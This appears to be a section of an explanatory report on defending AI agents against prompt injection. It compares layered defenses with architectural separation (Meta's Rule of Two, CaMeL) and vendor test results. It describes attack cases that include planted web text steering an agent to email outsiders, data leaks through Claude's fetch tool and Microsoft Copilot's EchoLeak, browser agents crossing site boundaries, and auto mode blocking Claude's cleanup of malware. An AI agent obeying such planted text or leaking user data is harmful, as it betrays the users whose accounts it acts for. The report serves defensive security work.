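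Figures from different experiments mostly can't be compared. With verification prompting, the share of reports that recommended the wrong product fell from 20% to 8.8%. With instruction hardening, the share of runs in which an agent obeyed a command fell from 58.2% to 14.3%, on tasks chosen for their vulnerability. The lower final figure doesn't make verification prompting the better defense. DeepResearchGuard's 53.7% is the rate of successful defenses, so higher is better, and most of the problems it covers came from users. Wu and colleagues' stopping rates have a different denominator at each stage, so even two rates for the same agent can't be added together.

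## Defense in depth or architectural separation

A developer can choose between two approaches to protecting a whole agent. Defense in depth puts several imperfect defenses in sequence, so that one may catch what another misses. Architectural separation limits what planted text can do once the model follows it.

### What five layers add up to

Suppose an agent has five layers of defense and each one misses 30% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all five is

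0.3^5 ≈ 0.24%

Five rather mediocre defenses would together let through about one attack in 400. Building a single defense that good would be much harder, which is the main argument for layering defenses.

But suppose that 10% of attacks escape every layer. Each layer still misses 30% overall, so it misses about 22% of the other attacks. The share that gets past n layers is then

s + (1 − s) × m^n

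where s is the share of attacks that escape every layer, and m is each layer's miss rate on the rest. With five layers this comes to about 10%, roughly 40 times as much as before, although each layer is exactly as good as it was. A sixth layer would cut the 0.24% to 0.07% but would hardly change the 10%.

To find out which case she is in, a developer has to run the same attacks through all the layers and count how many get past every layer. Testing each layer alone can't show this.

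False alarms add up too. If any layer can block an item, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the five together block

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

of harmless items. If the layers tend to flag the same items, the total is lower, down to 1% if they always agree. Overlap between layers therefore reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

The developer could also require two layers to agree before anything is blocked. With independent errors, the options compare as follows:

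| What triggers a block | Attacks that get through | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, used alone | 30% | 1% |
| Any of five layers | 0.24% | 4.9% |
| At least two of five layers | 3.1% | 0.1% |

Voting works well for several detectors that read the same page, but less well across a whole pipeline, because the agent has already read the page by the time an auditor checks the email. An early layer could still flag a suspicious page for the auditor instead of discarding it.

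### Why layers miss the same attacks

One reason is that the layers may run on similar models. A developer can build a cleaner, a filter and an auditor by giving one language model three prompts, and a text that gets past the model in one job may get past it in the others. This doesn't always happen. When Chen and colleagues tested real attacks, models had flagged 74% of the planted instructions that they went on to follow. They didn't flag the other 26%, a much higher share than the 3 to 4% that the best prompted detector missed, although weaker models may account for some of the difference.

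Similar training data has the same effect. Many detectors are trained on the same few public collections of attacks, and Liu found that detectors work best on inputs that resemble their training data. They may therefore all miss an attack that takes an unfamiliar form.

The most damaging overlap between layers is probably the assumption that an attack contains a command. Layers built on that assumption find nothing in the claim version of the forum thread, so s is close to 100% for this kind of attack, and adding more layers of the same kind doesn't help. A layer that checks who published the claim, or whether anyone else supports it, has at least some chance of catching the attack.

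Attackers also look for text that every layer misses. A miss rate of 30% is an average over a fixed collection of attacks, but an attacker can keep revising a text until it resembles the ones that get through. In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time.

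That study tested each defense separately, so it doesn't show how well they would work when stacked. If five layers each missed 90% of adaptive attacks and their misses were independent, together they would still stop 41%. It should also be harder to write one text that gets past all five layers than to write a separate text for each. But an attacker who gets feedback from the whole stack can revise the text against all five layers at once, so assuming independence would be optimistic.

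### Four layers in one test

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested four defenses separately and then together. Their system used six agents to analyze financial documents. One retrieved company filings, others did calculations and checked compliance, and a coordinator assigned the work. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts each, on three older models, including GPT-4o, and reported the highest success rate among the models. At the start, the only protection was warnings in each agent's instructions.

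They then added these defenses:

- **Signed messages** let an agent verify which other agent sent a message.
- **A sanitizer** between agents checks each message's format and length and looks for instructions.
- **Limited tools** give each agent only the tools its role requires, enforced by software outside the model.
- **A monitor** looks for unusual patterns in who sends messages to whom.

The table shows success rates for attacks planted in tool results, where the forum thread would appear, and for attacks that manipulate the coordinator. The predicted rate is the starting rate multiplied by the share of attacks that each defense let through when tested alone.

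| Defense | Planted in tool results | Aimed at the coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings only | 43% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 43% | 18% |
| Sanitizer | 9.5% | 22% |
| Limited tools | 34% | 16% |
| Monitor | 38% | 4.5% |
| All four, predicted if misses are independent | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| All four, measured | 4.6% | 3.4% |

The stack did somewhat better than predicted against planted tool results and worse than predicted against attacks on the coordinator, though the latter difference is only about three attacks out of 150 and could be chance. For both kinds of attack, one defense accounted for most of the reduction. The monitor alone cut successful attacks on the coordinator to 4.5%, and the other three defenses together removed only about one more percentage point.

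Paul and Nandy report an overall attack success rate of 4.2% with all four defenses, down from 31.2%. Averaging their category results, weighted by the number of attack types, gives 3.2% instead of 4.2%, though the same calculation reproduces the 31.2% exactly. Whichever figure is right, the attack texts were finalized before the defenses were added. The researchers had revised some of them to get past the warnings, but not to get past the four defenses.

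The stack added only 225 milliseconds to a workflow of about five seconds. False alarms could be a bigger problem than the delay. The sanitizer's classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless messages, and a typical workflow has 15 messages between agents. If the errors are independent, about 30% of clean workflows would have at least one false alarm. Paul and Nandy don't report how many legitimate tasks the protected system completed.

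### The case for limiting what a fooled model can do

Supporters of separation object to relying on a low miss rate at all. Willison, who proposed the dual-model pattern, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out, which he calls the lethal trifecta. An agent with all three can leak the data if a single attack works. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, recounts how EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

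In one public challenge, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. Willison found this encouraging but still advised against any deployment where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

CaMeL, a design from Google and ETH Zurich, takes this reasoning further with a plan that planted text cannot rewrite, even if it fools the model that reads it. David C recommends the work in his post for the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He compares prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program into using its authority for them. Programmers can usually fix this problem in ordinary software, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that developers can only reduce the risk and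 the damage.

He therefore prioritizes fixed safeguards on the agent's actions over attempts to keep malicious text out. One rule he likes, from a social media exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading the camping-forum thread, the power-station agent could do only what a stranger on the forum may do, so it couldn't send email from the user's account.

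David C accepts layered defenses and recommends marking outside text and keeping detailed logs, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts can reveal them. Calculations of how layers combine leave out this advantage. But he warns against lists of banned phrases, because attackers can always reword an attack, and against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

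### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the argument into a checklist. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

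Willison (2025) explains in *New prompt injection papers* that the rule draws on the lethal trifecta and on an older rule from Google's Chrome team. An agent that needs all three properties must have its actions approved by a person or checked in another reliable way.

One of Meta's examples is a web research assistant with properties A and C. It can open any site and fill in forms, but its browser isn't logged in to the user's accounts, and it gets little private information beyond the request. Another is a travel assistant with A and B. It has access to the user's details, so it must ask her before it books anything, and it may open only web addresses that came from trusted sources.

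The power-station agent has all three properties, because it reads the forum, looks in the user's contacts and sends an email. The easiest fix, which Meta accepts, is to restrict C so that it can send email only to trusted recipients. The agent can then still send the brother his comparison, but it can't email the outside address.

Splitting the task into two sessions can still let untrusted text reach the second one. Suppose the agent researches in a session without access to the contacts, and a fresh session sends the report. If the model in the fresh session reads the report, it is again processing text that strangers influenced. Ordinary software could attach the report without showing it to that model, as in the dual-model pattern. Memory can also carry text from one session to the next. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents within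 ten days in July 2026, with methods that included poisoned memory.

Meta also seems to underestimate the risk of agents with only A and C. It argues that an injection has no meaningful impact when an agent can't reach anything sensitive. That is true in an isolated test environment, but a research assistant that can submit forms on any website could follow an injected command to post the seller's reply on ten more forums.

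### What separation costs and what it misses

The usual objection to separation is that it makes agents less useful. Even the person who proposed the rule about dropping privileges conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent the power-station agent from reading the web and then sending an email, as the user asked. Less strict designs such as FIDES and CaMeL also complete fewer tasks than an ordinary agent.

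A company deciding whether to accept the loss should also consider that if a restricted agent can't finish common tasks, some users will turn the restrictions off.

A more basic objection is that false content, like the seller's claims, can do harm without any privileged action. Meta says its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answer, which it counts among the "lower consequence" outcomes. That label suits false claims about a mediocre power station, but it suits false medical advice less well. Zhang and colleagues got an agent to name a nonexistent compound in answers to questions from medical-supplement communities.

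Fixed rules can also have gaps. To prevent leaks through web addresses, Claude's page-fetching tool was supposed to open only exact addresses that came from the user or a search. But the tool could also follow links inside the pages it fetched, and in July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had used this gap to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following those links. A fixed rule is still easier to repair than a model, because the developer can see exactly what it permits and remove the exception.

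An agent can also bypass an existing separation. Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which generally stops one website from reading another's data. According to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in agents early in 2026, and in four of them an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site. This was possible because the agent had access to both sites, even though the browser still kept them apart.

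### How Google, OpenAI and Anthropic combine them

The companies that sell browsing agents mostly use layers, with some separation around the most dangerous actions.

In December 2025, Google described its design for the agent in Chrome. A classifier scans pages for injections, and a separate model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. That model sees a description of the action but not the web page, so planted text can't reach it directly. Chrome also limits which sites the agent may read from and which it may act on, and the user must confirm sensitive steps such as payments. The site limits address the weakness the University of Washington team found, as long as the list of sites for each task stays short.

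In *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, Lang (2026) reports that OpenAI compares prompt injection to social engineering, in which a con artist talks an employee into something. A company can't make its staff impossible to fool, but it can limit what one employee may do alone. OpenAI's defenses include Safe Url, a check meant to keep private information from leaving through a web address. Lang also reports that sophisticated attacks succeed about half the time before countermeasures begin, but that figure is weak evidence of how often they succeed against the finished product.

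Anthropic trains its models to resist prompt injections and adds further safeguards around its browser extension. It measures the safeguards' effect by running an adaptive attacker against the model alone, the model with the original safeguards, and the model with improved ones. The fetch tool's address rule is the part of Anthropic's design closest to architectural separation.

Anthropic relies heavily on auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier decides whether a command may run without asking the user. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the command in one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands. This is a good argument for replacing routine approvals with a classifier. It is also worrying for Meta's rule, which depends on human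 approval when an agent has all three properties.

### Results with and without safeguards

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, contain the best available tests of complete stacks. The clearest comparison with and without safeguards is in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat describes. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so the safeguards stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

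These figures also show that assuming attempts are independent can be misleading. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would reach 79% after eight attempts (1 − 0.822^8), but it took 200. Some scenarios must have fallen quickly while others held out far longer. The setting also matters a great deal, since the same model resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, even without any safeguards.

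Results since then have been much better. The Decoder reports the figures for Claude Opus 5, including a test by the security firm Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the results for GPT-5.6, and Cross reports those for GPT-6 Sol.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
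| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI's tests with planted text | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI's tests with planted text | 2.87% |

The earlier Opus 4.8 had a rate of 5.5% on the Gray Swan test. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic has since released a newer version, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

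OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't tell us whose agents are safer. Attacks planted in outside content, the main threat to a web agent, still succeed against OpenAI's models far more often than users' attempts to override the model's instructions, which succeeded only 0.01% of the time against GPT-6 Sol.

A score of zero also leaves the true success rate uncertain. With no successes in 129 independent scenarios, the rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. The same uncertainty applies to a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks across 72 scenarios succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode. If repeated attempts at one scenario tend to have the same result, the evidence is closer to 72 trials than to 720, and the upper limit is about 4% instead of 0.4%.

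Outsiders have kept getting past browser agents' defenses. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to bypass their guardrails and leak credentials. Claude for Chrome was among the agents broken in July. These attacks predate Opus 5, so they don't contradict its perfect browser score.

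In August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported another attack, this one involving Opus 5, that he said worked against auto mode 80% of the time. The agent never obeyed a planted command, so the attack wasn't strictly a prompt injection, and a test made up of planted commands wouldn't have included it. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode, the layer that had approved the harmful step, blocked the cleanup. Willison agreed with Rehberger that unattended coding agents belong in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys.

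New benchmarks can also produce successful attacks when older ones no longer do. *FrontierBreach*, from PromptArmor, a security company that shares its name with the cleaner, tests agents on long business tasks. The company says it is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, but its result is a reminder that a zero attack success rate applies only to the attacks tested.

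### Separation for actions, layers for the report

The arguments for layers and for separation mostly concern different harms, so a developer can use both. For the power-station task, a hybrid could work like this:

1. The agent does its research in a browser that isn't logged in to anything, and without access to the user's contacts, private notes or email.
2. Several layers weigh sources, remove hidden text, look for planted commands and check claims against other pages.
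3. Ordinary software attaches the finished report to an email and sends it only to the brother's address from the contacts.

If the layers miss the planted text, the worst outcome is a bad report, because no email can go to the outside address.

The tests of SPILLWAY and ROPE support this division of labor. SPILLWAY's fixed check on recipients stopped the attacks by itself, while its cleaner helped the agent finish more work. Most of the attacks that got past ROPE's fixed rules changed only what the agent wrote.

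Paul and Nandy's results are also consistent with this. Limiting each agent's tools prevented every observed attempt to use a tool outside the agent's role, but it cut the success rate of attacks using planted tool results only from 43% to 34%. An agent could still misuse its permitted tools or pass a corrupted result to the next agent. The sanitizer was much more effective against these attacks.

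Separating the actions also changes how strict the filters should be. Once a planted page can only distort a report, discarding every suspect page may do more harm than good. The developer could keep such pages and label them instead, so that the hobbyist's blog would not be discarded by mistake.

Nobody has established how well content layers work together. Luo and colleagues tested each of their defenses against the invented buying criterion separately. Verification prompting cut attack success from 20% to 8.8%, and provenance tagging cut it to 15%. If the two defenses stop entirely different attacks, using both would cut the rate to about 3.8%. If verification already stops every attack that tagging stops, the rate would stay at 8.8%. If each defense misses attacks independently of the other, the rate would be 6.6%. These estimates assume that neither defense interferes with the other,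 and they don't account for the correct recommendations that verification prompting loses.

Content layers can also miss the same problem, because most of them depend on honest pages that address the same question. If the hobbyist had never run the test, all these layers could work as designed and still find nothing that contradicts the seller's 30-hour figure. The agent could then report only that the figure comes from one anonymous reply and that it found no supporting test.
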